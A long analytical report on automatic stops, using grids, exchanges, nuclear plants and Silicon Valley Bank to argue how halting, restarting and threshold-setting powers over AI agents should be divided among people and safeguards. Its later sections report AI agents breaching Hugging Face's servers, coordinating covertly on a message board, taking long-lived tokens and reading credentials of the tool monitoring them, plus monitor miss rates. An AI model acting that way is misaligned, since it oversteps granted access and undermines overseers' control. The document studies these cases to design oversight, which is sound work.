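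Economists call this rush towards a threshold the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam explained in 1994 why it could happen. A trader who expects a halt has a reason to trade earlier, which makes the halt more likely. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a fuller mathematical model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), and also found that a breaker can make prices more volatile before it is triggered.

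Evidence from real markets is mixed. Lee, Ready and Seguin (1994) compared halts on the New York Stock Exchange with similar moments when trading continued. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230% higher and prices were 50% to 115% more volatile. However, exchanges often halt trading because important news is coming, and the comparison can only partly correct for that. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, studied the American pauses introduced after the flash crash. The pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped traders find a new price, but volatility rose afterwards.

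The revised market-wide circuit breakers in the US halted trading on four days in March 2020. An industry working group concluded that they had worked as intended, without a significant magnet effect. The wider gap between the 7% and 13% thresholds may have helped, since the market never reached the second.

Kirilenko and colleagues favour short trading pauses followed by an orderly reopening. The evidence supports this when orders are triggering more orders, as on 6 May 2010. It gives much less reason to expect a halt to calm people who have decided to sell and can see that trading is about to stop.

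### Nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor has an automatic shutdown system that is separate from its ordinary controls. Several sensors measure each important quantity, such as the reactor's power, pressure or coolant flow. If enough of them, typically two out of four, show that it has passed a limit, the system drops or pushes the control rods into the core. This takes a few seconds and stops the chain reaction. Operators can order a shutdown themselves, but they can't normally interrupt one that has started. Designers calculate the limits, the regulator approves them as part of the plant's licence, and the company running the plant can't change them without permission.

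Many countries also require designers to assume that nobody touches the controls for a set period after an accident begins. In Germany and Britain the period is generally 30 minutes. An American standard varies it by type of accident and task. The designers of the AP1000, a newer reactor that uses gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling, allowed 72 hours. Operators may still act sooner, but the safety case can't depend on it, so they have time to work out what has happened.

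Operators need time to understand a failure because a hasty correction can cause a disaster. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within about eight seconds, and emergency pumps started within two minutes. But a valve had stuck open and was letting coolant escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the system held too much water, and cut back the pumps a few minutes later. Nobody closed off the leak for more than two hours, and about half of the core melted.

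Automatic shutdown can fail too. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey in February 1983, the automatic system twice sent a shutdown signal, but the switches that should have released the control rods did not open. Operators shut the reactor down by hand both times, the second time within about half a minute. After the first failure, they did not realise that the automatic system had not worked.

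A reactor still needs cooling after a successful shutdown because radioactive material in the fuel continues to produce heat, initially about 6% or 7% of full power. At Fukushima on 11 March 2011, the three reactors that were running shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami arrived about 50 minutes later and cut off most of the power for cooling, and all three cores melted.

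### Silicon Valley Bank

A bank run is also self-reinforcing, since each withdrawal gives other customers a reason to leave. On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the failure. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, but the California regulator closed it that morning, less than two days after the announcement. The Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank* gives the same sequence of events.

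Wachovia lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days in 2008, and Washington Mutual lost $19 billion over 16. Silicon Valley Bank lost deposits more than 30 times as fast as either. In the same week as Silicon Valley Bank's run, Signature Bank lost 20% of its deposits within hours, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison*.

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, acted over months and years. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, the oldest from June 2019. In November 2021, 16 months before the run, supervisors reported six weaknesses in its preparations for withdrawals. They first lowered its ratings in August 2022. They spent more than seven months drafting an agreement that would have required improvements, but the bank failed before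 they delivered it.

Supervisors therefore had plenty of time to act while the weaknesses were growing, but almost none once the run began. The bank's managers had also weakened its internal warnings. When the bank exceeded its own limit on interest-rate risk in April 2022, they changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk. They also adopted less severe assumptions later that year, when the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals.

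Banks have some protection set in advance. Deposit insurance removes most people's reason to join a bank run, but it covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and about 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. Since 1991, American law has required supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below certain levels. Silicon Valley Bank never triggered this rule, because its official capital ratio of 12% left out most of the fall in value of its securities. As with the frequency relays in Spain, the threshold applied to a quantity that did not show the danger in time.

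A new review by an outside firm, Starling, disputes parts of the Federal Reserve's account of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026) presents the firm's work. *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports Starling's finding that supervisors knew or should have known about the main weaknesses by March 2022, a year before the bank failed. Starling blames the delay on a fear of acting without certainty and confusion about who could decide. The Federal Reserve's earlier review also gave weight to looser rules for medium-sized banks, pressure from above to collect more evidence, and social media. Starling rejects the looser rules as a cause of the delay and finds that 96% of the social media discussion came after the bank was certain to fail.

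Campbell (2026) reports in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* that the new findings are preliminary and assess three earlier government reviews. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), a critic asked whether another review was a waste of money. Both reviews accept that supervisors were slow, and the disagreement is over why.

The Federal Reserve now sends senior officials a monthly report on unresolved concerns, and it was still restructuring supervision on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026). Monthly reports could help with weaknesses that grow over a year, but not during a run that lasts two days. An existing emergency power protected other banks that week. On Sunday 12 March, the government guaranteed all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, and the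 Federal Reserve offered new loans to other banks.

### Applying these methods to AI

Automatic stops work best when instruments can measure the danger directly, when stopping leads to a safe state, and when operators have enough experience to set the threshold. AI systems meet these conditions in some uses and not in others:

| System | What a stop can measure | What happens after a stop | Experience |
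|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | Frequency | Some customers lose power, and the rest of the grid keeps running | Small disturbances every day for about a century |
| Stock exchange | Price | Trading waits, and nobody can sell | American market-wide halts on five days since 1988 |
| Nuclear reactor | Power, pressure, temperature | The chain reaction ends, but the fuel needs cooling | About 20,000 reactor-years |
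| AI agents in a sealed test | Connections to the outside | The test ends | A few years |
| AI agents doing essential work | Spending and the number of actions, but not intent | Work stops half-finished | Very little |

Some harms from AI agents are easy to count, such as the money an agent spends, the records it copies or the files it deletes. A limit connected directly to the agent's permissions would stop the agent when it reached that limit, whereas Knight's $2 million limit failed to stop its trading. Nobody has a comparable measure of whether an agent is deceiving its supervisors. A rule against any message between supposedly isolated agents would have halted OpenAI's run by 27 June 2026, but only if somebody had thought of the rule beforehand.

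The safe state depends on the agent's job. Stopping a test wastes some computing time and delays the results. Stopping an agent while it is moving a hospital's records to a new system might leave doctors without either version. Grid engineers face a similar problem. They can't switch off a continent, so they decide in advance which customers to disconnect. Companies that rely on agents could likewise decide which tasks to stop first, although this would be harder if the agents depend on one another's results.

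The largest gap between AI oversight and these industries is experience. The physics of a power grid changes slowly, and engineers have learned how it responds from thousands of ordinary disturbances. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a threshold that suits one model may be too loose for the next, or may halt harmless work so often that staff switch it off. China's stock market circuit breaker used a design familiar from other countries, but the regulator found in the first week that its thresholds did not suit Chinese investors.

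Traders, unlike reactors, also change their behaviour because they know where the limit is, and AI agents might too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face stayed below its thresholds at first, though perhaps not on purpose. An agent that recognised an approaching halt might hurry to finish, as investors did in China, but this is conjecture. So the record of exchanges, including their failures, is probably a better guide to AI than that of nuclear plants.

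A trading halt also has to cover everywhere orders can go. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading alone in 2010, orders went to other exchanges. In July 2026, OpenAI could stop its agents' runs but could not cut off their access to Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face could not stop the runs. American regulators could impose the same halt on every stock exchange within about five weeks because one agency already had authority over all of them. No agency has that authority over both the companies that build AI agents and the companies whose systems those agents can reach.

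## Which control functions must be delegated downward, and which should stay at the top?

In power grids, exchanges and nuclear plants, slow bodies choose the limits and fast mechanisms enforce them. AI companies and governments can divide control functions similarly. A workable rule is to give each function to the highest oversight layer that can perform it within the harm time and with adequate information.

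### The allocation rule

The time condition excludes layers that would act only after the damage was done, and the information condition excludes those that would have to guess. A regulator might be able to phone an order to a company within an hour, but if it doesn't know which agents are at fault, it can only stop everything or trust the company's own diagnosis.

Of the remaining layers, the highest is usually the best choice because it answers to more of the people a mistake would hurt. The team running a test wants to finish it and the executives want to release the model on time, while a regulator has less to gain from either.

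Many political systems start from the opposite presumption. The EU's principle of subsidiarity leaves a decision to the member states unless the Union can achieve the aim better, partly because people close to a problem tend to understand it best. The information condition addresses much of this concern. If only the duty staff understand a fault, the decision goes to them even when the executives have time to make it.

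A layer also has to be fast enough for the number of cases it will receive. Executives who need four hours per incident can meet a five-hour limit when one incident arrives, but not when three arrive on the same afternoon.

Sometimes no layer of human oversight is fast enough. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that letting a system run faster than humans can respond is itself a decision to give away control. They would forbid this unless two people approve it beforehand.

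### Deadlines for each function

The harm time sets a deadline only for functions that reduce damage already under way. Other functions have their own deadlines, or none if the activity can wait for a decision.

| Function | What sets the deadline | Who should usually hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | The harm time, minus the time the rest of the response takes | Automated safeguards, with people checking samples |
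| Throttling (slowing the system down) | The time until duty staff can act | Automated safeguards |
| Halting | The harm time | Duty staff, or safeguards if staff are too slow |
| Revoking access | The harm time | Duty staff, or safeguards if staff are too slow |
| Isolating (cutting network connections) | The harm time | Duty staff, or safeguards if staff are too slow |
| Notifying outsiders | The time they need to protect themselves | Duty staff for victims, executives for regulators and the public |
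| Restarting | How long people can manage without the system | Executives, or the board after a serious breach |
| Setting thresholds | How soon the present ones go out of date | The board or a regulator |
| Accepting the remaining risk | None | The board for the company's own losses, public bodies for harm to others |
| Changing the system's purpose | None | Executives or the board |
| Punishing | How long the evidence lasts | The board, regulators and courts |

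Responders can revoke a single agent's access only if that agent has its own credentials. Before the Hugging Face incident, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package server, so responders could not have revoked it for one agent without cutting off the others. OpenAI has since removed the shared credential from new research workloads.

A company whose agents have entered another firm's network must consider that firm's harm time as well as its own. If the victim has 133 minutes and needs 60 of them to cut off access, a warning must arrive within 73 minutes. Waiting for lawyers and executives could take that long. Duty staff should therefore be free to warn a victim by phone. Reports to regulators are due within days, so they can go through the executives.

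A board can accept the risk of losing the company's money, but it has no mandate to accept risks on behalf of strangers. Regulators and legislatures have a better claim to set limits on those risks, even if they will never know the product as well as the company does.

Decisions to change a system's purpose belong near the top because they alter the harm time for everything else. Suppose a company lets its customer service agent issue refunds as well as answer questions. A fault that once only produced wrong answers can now lose money every minute, so some powers that executives held before the change may have to move down to the duty staff.

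Punishment needs a fair hearing, so it should be slow. The main risk of delay is losing evidence, since companies keep activity records for only a limited time. Duty staff therefore need the power to preserve records at once, but they shouldn't judge who was to blame.

### Why halting can go lower than restarting

Halting needs much less certainty than restarting. Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *D* the cost of letting a real fault run, and *C* the cost of a needless halt. On average, halting is the cheaper choice if:

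*p > C / (C + D)*

If a needless halt costs $10,000 and a real fault would cost $990,000, halting is justified when the chance of a real fault exceeds 1%. An engineer who sees a 5% chance that the alert is real knows enough to halt. The same threshold applies after the repair, when restarting makes sense only if the chance that the fault remains is below 1%. An engineer who is 95% sure of the repair needs a wider investigation to reach 99%, and the halt provides time for one.

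The threshold for acting depends on the costs. If staying down longer would cost $110,000, restarting makes sense with up to a 10% chance that the fault remains. The team waiting for its results feels that cost most, which is a reason to let somebody else decide. If stopping a transfer of hospital records halfway could do $1 million of damage, duty staff should stop it only if the alert is more likely than not to be real.

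Several people can each hold the power to order a halt, because two orders to stop never contradict each other. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where controllers ask every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Before a restart, someone has to collect the objections and check that each has an answer, which requires a view of the whole organisation.

The senior people who oversaw OpenAI's restart of 7 July 2026 had enough time to make the decision, but they did not know about the agents' message board. Moving the decision up to the board of directors would not have helped. A better safeguard would be to require a written explanation of the fault before a restart, agreed by the responders who had investigated each earlier alert.

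Thresholds should be set by a layer above the people who work under them, because those people have reasons to loosen a limit that interrupts their work and wakes them at night. Silicon Valley Bank's managers, for example, changed a model's assumptions when the bank exceeded its own risk limit. A reasonable compromise is to let lower layers tighten a threshold at once but require approval from above to loosen it. Legislatures are poorly placed to set exact numbers, though, since AI capabilities may have outgrown them by the next revision. A legislature can set the aim and the penalties and leave the figures to a regulator or a board.

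### A fault with a harm time of 133 minutes

Suppose a company's AI agents start locking customers out of their accounts by mistake. Ten customers are affected at first, and the number doubles every 20 minutes because the agents copy one another's faulty rule. The company can tolerate 1,000 lockouts, so the harm time is 133 minutes.

Six layers of oversight could respond to a fault. An automated safeguard takes 5 seconds, duty staff 30 minutes, executives 4 hours, the board 5 days, a regulator 15 days and the legislature a year. Each time runs from the start of the fault until the correction takes effect.

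Duty staff are the highest layer that can halt the agents in time. About 28 customers would be locked out by the time they acted. Executives would act far too late, after about 41,000 lockouts. The safeguard could halt the agents after ten lockouts, but sparing 18 customers would hardly justify losing a person's judgment about whether the alert was real. The safeguard can still throttle the agents immediately, and halt them if nobody has answered after 60 minutes, when 80 customers would be locked out. Duty staff should also have the authority to revoke access, isolate the agents and warn affected customers.

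Once the agents have stopped, there are no more lockouts, and the deadline for restarting the agents depends on how long the company can manage without them. If it can manage for only two days, the executives have time to decide but the board doesn't. Two weeks would give the board enough time, although the directors would depend on others to explain what caused the lockouts.

The company may need to revise its thresholds about every seven months as its models improve. The board and the regulator can act quickly enough to do that, but the legislature can't. The regulator probably knows too little about this product to choose the 60-minute timer, so the board should choose it, within any ceiling the regulator sets on harm to customers.

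If the lockouts doubled every 90 seconds instead, the harm time would fall to ten minutes, and the power to halt would have to move down to the safeguard. The table below gives the answer for a range of harm times. It limits the response to half the available time.

| Harm time | Highest layer that can halt in time | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | None with enough margin | Remove the permission beforehand |
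| 10 minutes | Automated safeguard | Choose the trigger in advance |
| 133 minutes | Duty staff | Give them the power to halt, with the safeguard as a backup |
| 12 hours | Executives | Let duty staff pause the system until the executives decide |
| 60 days | Regulator | Supply the evidence, and correct the fault without waiting for an order |
| 5 years | Legislature | Publish data that would reveal the trend |

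Decisions about revoking access, isolation and warning victims move up or down the hierarchy with the decision to halt. The powers to restart, set thresholds and punish stay where they are, because their deadlines don't depend on the harm time, though a short harm time makes the choice of threshold more important. A person with 133 minutes can notice a badly chosen trigger and overrule it, but nobody can do that in ten minutes, so the board has to apply beforehand all the judgment that duty staff would have used during the incident.

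Duty staff should keep the power to pause the system even when harm would take longer to occur, because a needless pause does little harm and pausing gives the executives more time to think. The executives should have the final say on whether the system stays off.

### Standing authority and default stops

Standing authority is power granted in advance to act when stated conditions are met, without asking again. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this sort of delegation with a power of attorney, which is valid only in writing, for a named person, within limits, and in a form that the grantor can take back. For duty staff, a grant might state:

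- who holds the power on each shift
- which alerts or measurements trigger it
- which systems the holder may halt, isolate or disconnect
- how long the halt lasts and who may extend it
- whom the holder must inform afterwards.

Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, notes that companies already record who may sign for what. An analyst does not get signing rights on the treasury account just for being brilliant. Neely finds that most companies using AI have no such record for their agents.

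Giving people the authority to pause a system does little good if they are afraid to use it. An engineer who has to justify a $10,000 pause to an angry manager will wait for more evidence than the calculation above requires. On a Toyota production line, any worker can stop production by pulling a cord, and nobody may punish them for it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would also give outside supervisors a short emergency stop that only a higher, independent body could extend. The time limit protects a company from an indefinite shutdown ordered by one person, but it could also let a dangerous system restart just because the higher body was slow. One way to guard against both problems is to let the supervisor's order lapse but require a named person at the company to approve the restart.

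A default stop is a rule that activity halts unless a responsible person confirms in time that it may continue. Trains have long used a similar device that applies the brakes if the driver does not respond to a regular signal. For AI agents, an alert or a clock starts a timer, and the person on duty receives a request. If they confirm, the agents continue for a fixed period, but if nobody answers, an automated safeguard stops them.

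The timer has to leave time for detecting the fault and for the halt to work. If the harm time is 133 minutes, detection takes 15 and the halt takes 10, the wait cannot exceed 108 minutes. If the whole response should use only half of the harm time, that limit drops to about 41 minutes.

Bolling (2026), in *When the machine should stop and call a human*, distinguishes involving a person from merely notifying them. If a company only notifies its staff, the agents keep working while the message sits unread. If the agents stop by default, a message can safely go unread, but some of the stops will be unnecessary. Stopping by default suits tests and batch jobs better than work that cannot safely stop halfway.

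### Spending limits, rate limits and permissions that expire

A rate limit can give a particular layer time to respond. The highest safe rate is the tolerable loss divided by that layer's response time. If a company can tolerate losing $30,000 and its duty staff respond in 30 minutes, its agents together should be able to spend no more than $1,000 a minute. For executives who take four hours, the limit would be $125 a minute.

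Ordinary work comes in bursts, so designers often allow a lump sum *b* and then a steady rate *r*. The most that agents can spend in a time *t* is then:

*b + rt*

With a $6,000 allowance and $500 a minute after that, agents could spend at most $21,000 before duty staff stopped them. A cap on total spending is simpler and needs no human response, but it also stops legitimate work once the agents reach it. Companies that handle large sums will probably want both limits.

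Expiring permissions limit harm that nobody has detected. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and a date on which it stops unless someone renews it. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents in use, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. A vendor of control tools paid for the survey, so the figures are rough. Bolling cites a similar figure from the consultancy Deloitte, which found that one company in five has a mature way of governing agents, although nearly three-quarters plan to use them within two years.

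How long a permission lasts can greatly affect oversight. OpenAI says that on 9 July 2026, agents obtained year-long access tokens for its package server. Tokens that lasted an hour would have forced the agents to return for new ones, giving monitors more chances to notice. This helps only if something outside the agent controls renewal, because otherwise the agent can keep extending its own access.

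Microsoft's *Applying security fundamentals to AI* (2026) suggests deciding where to put these limits by imagining the AI system as a very new, very junior employee, then asking when that person should stop and check with somebody and what information they should show. This helps find the consequential steps in a task, but it is less helpful for choosing numerical limits, because a junior employee doesn't work as hundreds of copies at once.

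### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident combine several of these instruments. Monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions now notify security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page on-duty staff at any hour, who may end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

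The rule requires an engineer to have evidence that nothing is wrong before continuing a test, instead of evidence that something is wrong before pausing it. This fits the low bar for halting, since a pause means only a delay and some lost computing time for OpenAI.

OpenAI is also building a system that automatically terminates evaluations if the people it pages don't respond within a short period. The stop would then happen by default, whereas under the 30-minute rule somebody still has to carry out the pause.

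The two 30-minute periods add up to at most an hour. If a monitor took 15 minutes to flag the behaviour, as in the earlier OpenAI case, the order to pause could come 75 minutes after the start. That would be soon enough for a harm time of 133 minutes, but with less margin than the one-half rule of thumb recommends. It would be too slow to stop a theft like the one at Hugging Face, where agents had live credentials 26 minutes after the breach, unless an earlier sign had set off the alert.

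The rule refers to the safety, security and research teams together. If the research team is satisfied that an alert is false but the security team isn't, the pause should go ahead, because one serious doubt is enough to justify halting.

Duty staff will also have to interpret less on their own. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that staff must escalate to more senior people, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The message board that responders found on 27 June would have matched that description, whatever they thought of it at the time. For training runs, OpenAI plans thresholds with three levels of response, roughly matched to how quickly the harm could grow: immediate containment, correction during the run, and correction before the next run.

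Authority over restarts is the least settled part. OpenAI has promised to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart, but it has not yet named who will approve restarts. One candidate is its Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, which assesses models and safeguards and advises the leadership. The group would have the seniority and breadth to decide, provided that responders sent it everything they knew.

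### Microsoft's draft code and controls outside the model

A person with authority to halt an AI system also needs the system to stop when ordered. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models and invited comments for six weeks. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the code would forbid models from ever resisting correction or shutdown, and would require them to count any violation of the code as a failure even if they complete the task. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that models could not expand their own goals, and that any agents they delegate work to would also have to shut down when ordered. Microsoft plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

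Both provisions Gibson describes support the allocation rule. The ban on expanding goals leaves changes of purpose to people. The duty on delegated agents helps make a halt complete, which matters because a few surviving copies can restart a growing problem within hours. But the code governs what a model does when it receives an order, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that somebody still has to hold the switch and decide to use it.

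Training a model to accept shutdown also doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat models like powerful employees, who can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control without being malicious. A company should assume from the start that a model is compromised, and an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut it down mid-task.

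Nadella therefore wants the controls on a model's access and actions to be outside the model. He relies on a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He also warns against using one opaque model to monitor another, and says that no model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence used to judge it.

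This limits how far down control can be delegated. A company can give an automated safeguard the power to halt an agent, but if the agent can switch off the safeguard, the company has in effect given that power to the agent. The danger is practical, since OpenAI's agents read credentials for the sensors of the security tool that was monitoring them. Nadella has a commercial interest in the argument because his company sells software for managing and securing AI, but the incident supports it independently.

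### Facilities that financial authorities prepare in advance

Financial authorities face the same problem when they lend to stop a panic. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could make a crisis unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks, because AI systems at different institutions may react quickly and in similar ways. Officials who debated each rescue would then act too late. Danielsson and Uthemann propose that authorities commit beforehand to facilities that provide money automatically once stated conditions occur.

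Central banks already run standing facilities, which lend to eligible banks on published terms without a new policy decision each time. Danielsson and Uthemann's proposal goes further by letting a measured condition trigger the support. The central bank's leaders would still decide who qualifies, what security borrowers must provide, how much support is available and what triggers it. They would make these decisions before a crisis, when they have time to consult lawyers and elected officials.

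Commitment could also calm a run by itself. Depositors who expect support have less reason to rush to withdraw their money, and trading programs that factor it in are less likely to rush to sell. China's circuit breaker, by contrast, gave investors a reason to sell sooner. But banks that expect a rescue may take more risks, and traders may try to push a price to the trigger. Central banks have often kept their intentions vague for this reason.

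Users also need to prepare before they can rely on a facility. Silicon Valley Bank had access to the Federal Reserve's ordinary emergency loans in March 2023, but it had not set aside enough securities as collateral to borrow what it needed in time. An AI company could make the same mistake by authorizing its duty staff to switch to a backup system that nobody had tested.

### What Article 14 requires

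Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much, and disregard or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. These measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

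The law is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Because this approval comes before any action, it can be slow without letting the harm begin.

Article 14 gives the people who watch the system the power to halt it, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use it to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The requirement that the system halt in a safe state is particularly useful because it makes designers consider what happens to half-finished work.

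But Article 14 sets no response time and does not specify who may restart a system. If damage is complete in nine seconds, a stop button that a person must press offers no protection. A court or regulator might find such oversight ineffective, but a clearer rule would require makers to state how quickly a system can cause harm and show that the overseer can act within that time. Article 14 does not apply yet, and an internal security test like OpenAI's would probably fall outside it.

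### Does delegation hollow out accountability?

Each delegation moves a decision away from people whom the public can question. Rosenbacke and colleagues believe that organisations lose control by giving it away one delegation at a time until nobody is in a position to say no, rather than by AI taking it. By their definition, control requires a person who can notice serious trouble, contest a decision, halt the system and undo the result, and who has something to lose by staying passive. An automated safeguard may detect trouble and halt the system, but it has nothing to lose. An agent stores an instruction without the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who gave the instruction has moved on.

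The reply is that the upper layer is accountable for the thresholds. If a safeguard fails to stop a rogue agent, or stops a hospital's agents needlessly, the board has to explain why it chose that trigger and who objected. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept the premise of this reply. They write that rules do not remove discretion but move it to whoever defines, measures and verifies the trigger.

Having a board set a threshold in advance can make it easier to hold people to account. The board can record the evidence, the dissent and the vote at its meeting, whereas an engineer who decides within ten minutes at three in the morning leaves little record of the reasons.

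But naming someone responsible for a control doesn't ensure that it works. Knight Capital's chief executive signed the certificate that the rule for brokers required, but the limit that could have saved the firm wasn't connected to the system that sent orders. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for a named owner, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. Such a test would have exposed Knight's unconnected limit. A company could do this for its 60-minute timer by naming the director who approved it, publishing how often it had halted the agents, and letting an outsider watch a test.

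Reviewers should judge a director's decision as well as its outcome, because harsh blame distorts behaviour. A surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients, and a director who expects punishment for every missed alarm can set a threshold so strict that the agents hardly work. A director who disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing should have a defence even if the threshold turns out to be wrong.

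Decisions not to act should also be recorded. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 2023 collapse of Credit Suisse, whose supervisor had worried about the bank for years but never used its strongest powers. If OpenAI had required a written reason for letting the run continue on 27 June and sent it to the leaders, they might have known about the message board before the restart.

*Who Can Say No?* draws most of its support from fifty older institutions, from referees to bank supervisors, rather than from measurements of what happens when companies delegate. Three of its four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions. Still, the reply about thresholds does not resolve its central worry. A company could make a hundred sensible delegations, each with a named owner, and then discover that it can no longer operate without its agents. It would still have the formal power to halt them, but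 using that power would do too much damage.

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people can take back delegated decisions if they have effective rights to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A board can check for these only by reviewing all the delegations together. It could, for example, switch the agents off for a day each year to see whether the staff can still do the essential work.

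## How reliable are automated safeguards and duty staff once they hold the power to stop?

Giving automated safeguards or duty staff the power to halt an AI system helps only if they notice the fault and act. In recent tests, people who had to approve an agent's actions one by one missed most of the dangerous ones. Automated monitors usually did better, but they also miss some, and even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm duty staff.

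### Approving one action after another

In its manual mode, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code asks the user for permission before it runs most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A model that automatically classifies commands as safe or dangerous blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

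The comparison may be too harsh on people. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier could replace them. But real users also approve 97% of these requests, and 62% have told the tool to stop asking about some or all commands. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate isn't necessarily a fault. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits before starting a job. A plan describes the whole job, while a permission request covers one command and may be one of hundreds that day.

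According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity identify what companies call approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking people to confirm actions.

People also make mistakes when they have time to look. They may accept a machine's output without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even though the information needed to catch the machine's mistake was in front of them.

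Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people catch defects that automatic checks miss in *Looks Fine to Me*. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but still passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run it and question the agent. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). When they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

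The time participants spent on a task was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

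A visible failure made participants more alert, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only one of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that duty staff who have just dealt with an incident may not stay alert for the rest of the shift.

These were laboratory tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) warns that most experiments on overseeing AI use artificial checking exercises, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI at work.

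### Rare faults and frequent alarms

People watching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Harmful runs by an AI agent are probably much rarer than one in 100.

An alarm should remove the need to watch continuously, but people stop responding quickly when most alarms are false, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In a 2014 study, Barbara Drew and colleagues counted more than 2.5 million alarms in one month from 77 intensive care beds at a California hospital. They found that 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false.

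More human review can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who judges the first 25 actions perfectly and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further action. When the safeguard sent all 125 actions to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% did. Both rates are high because Turan chose actions that were hard to judge. Turan also assumed the fatigue curve, so the simulation can't show how quickly real reviewers tire.

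### Published error rates of monitors

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for the first released version of the classifier. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed nine of 52 real actions (17%) in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

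Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, and its miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4% of those using the classifier and 6.3% of those using manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not asked for. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

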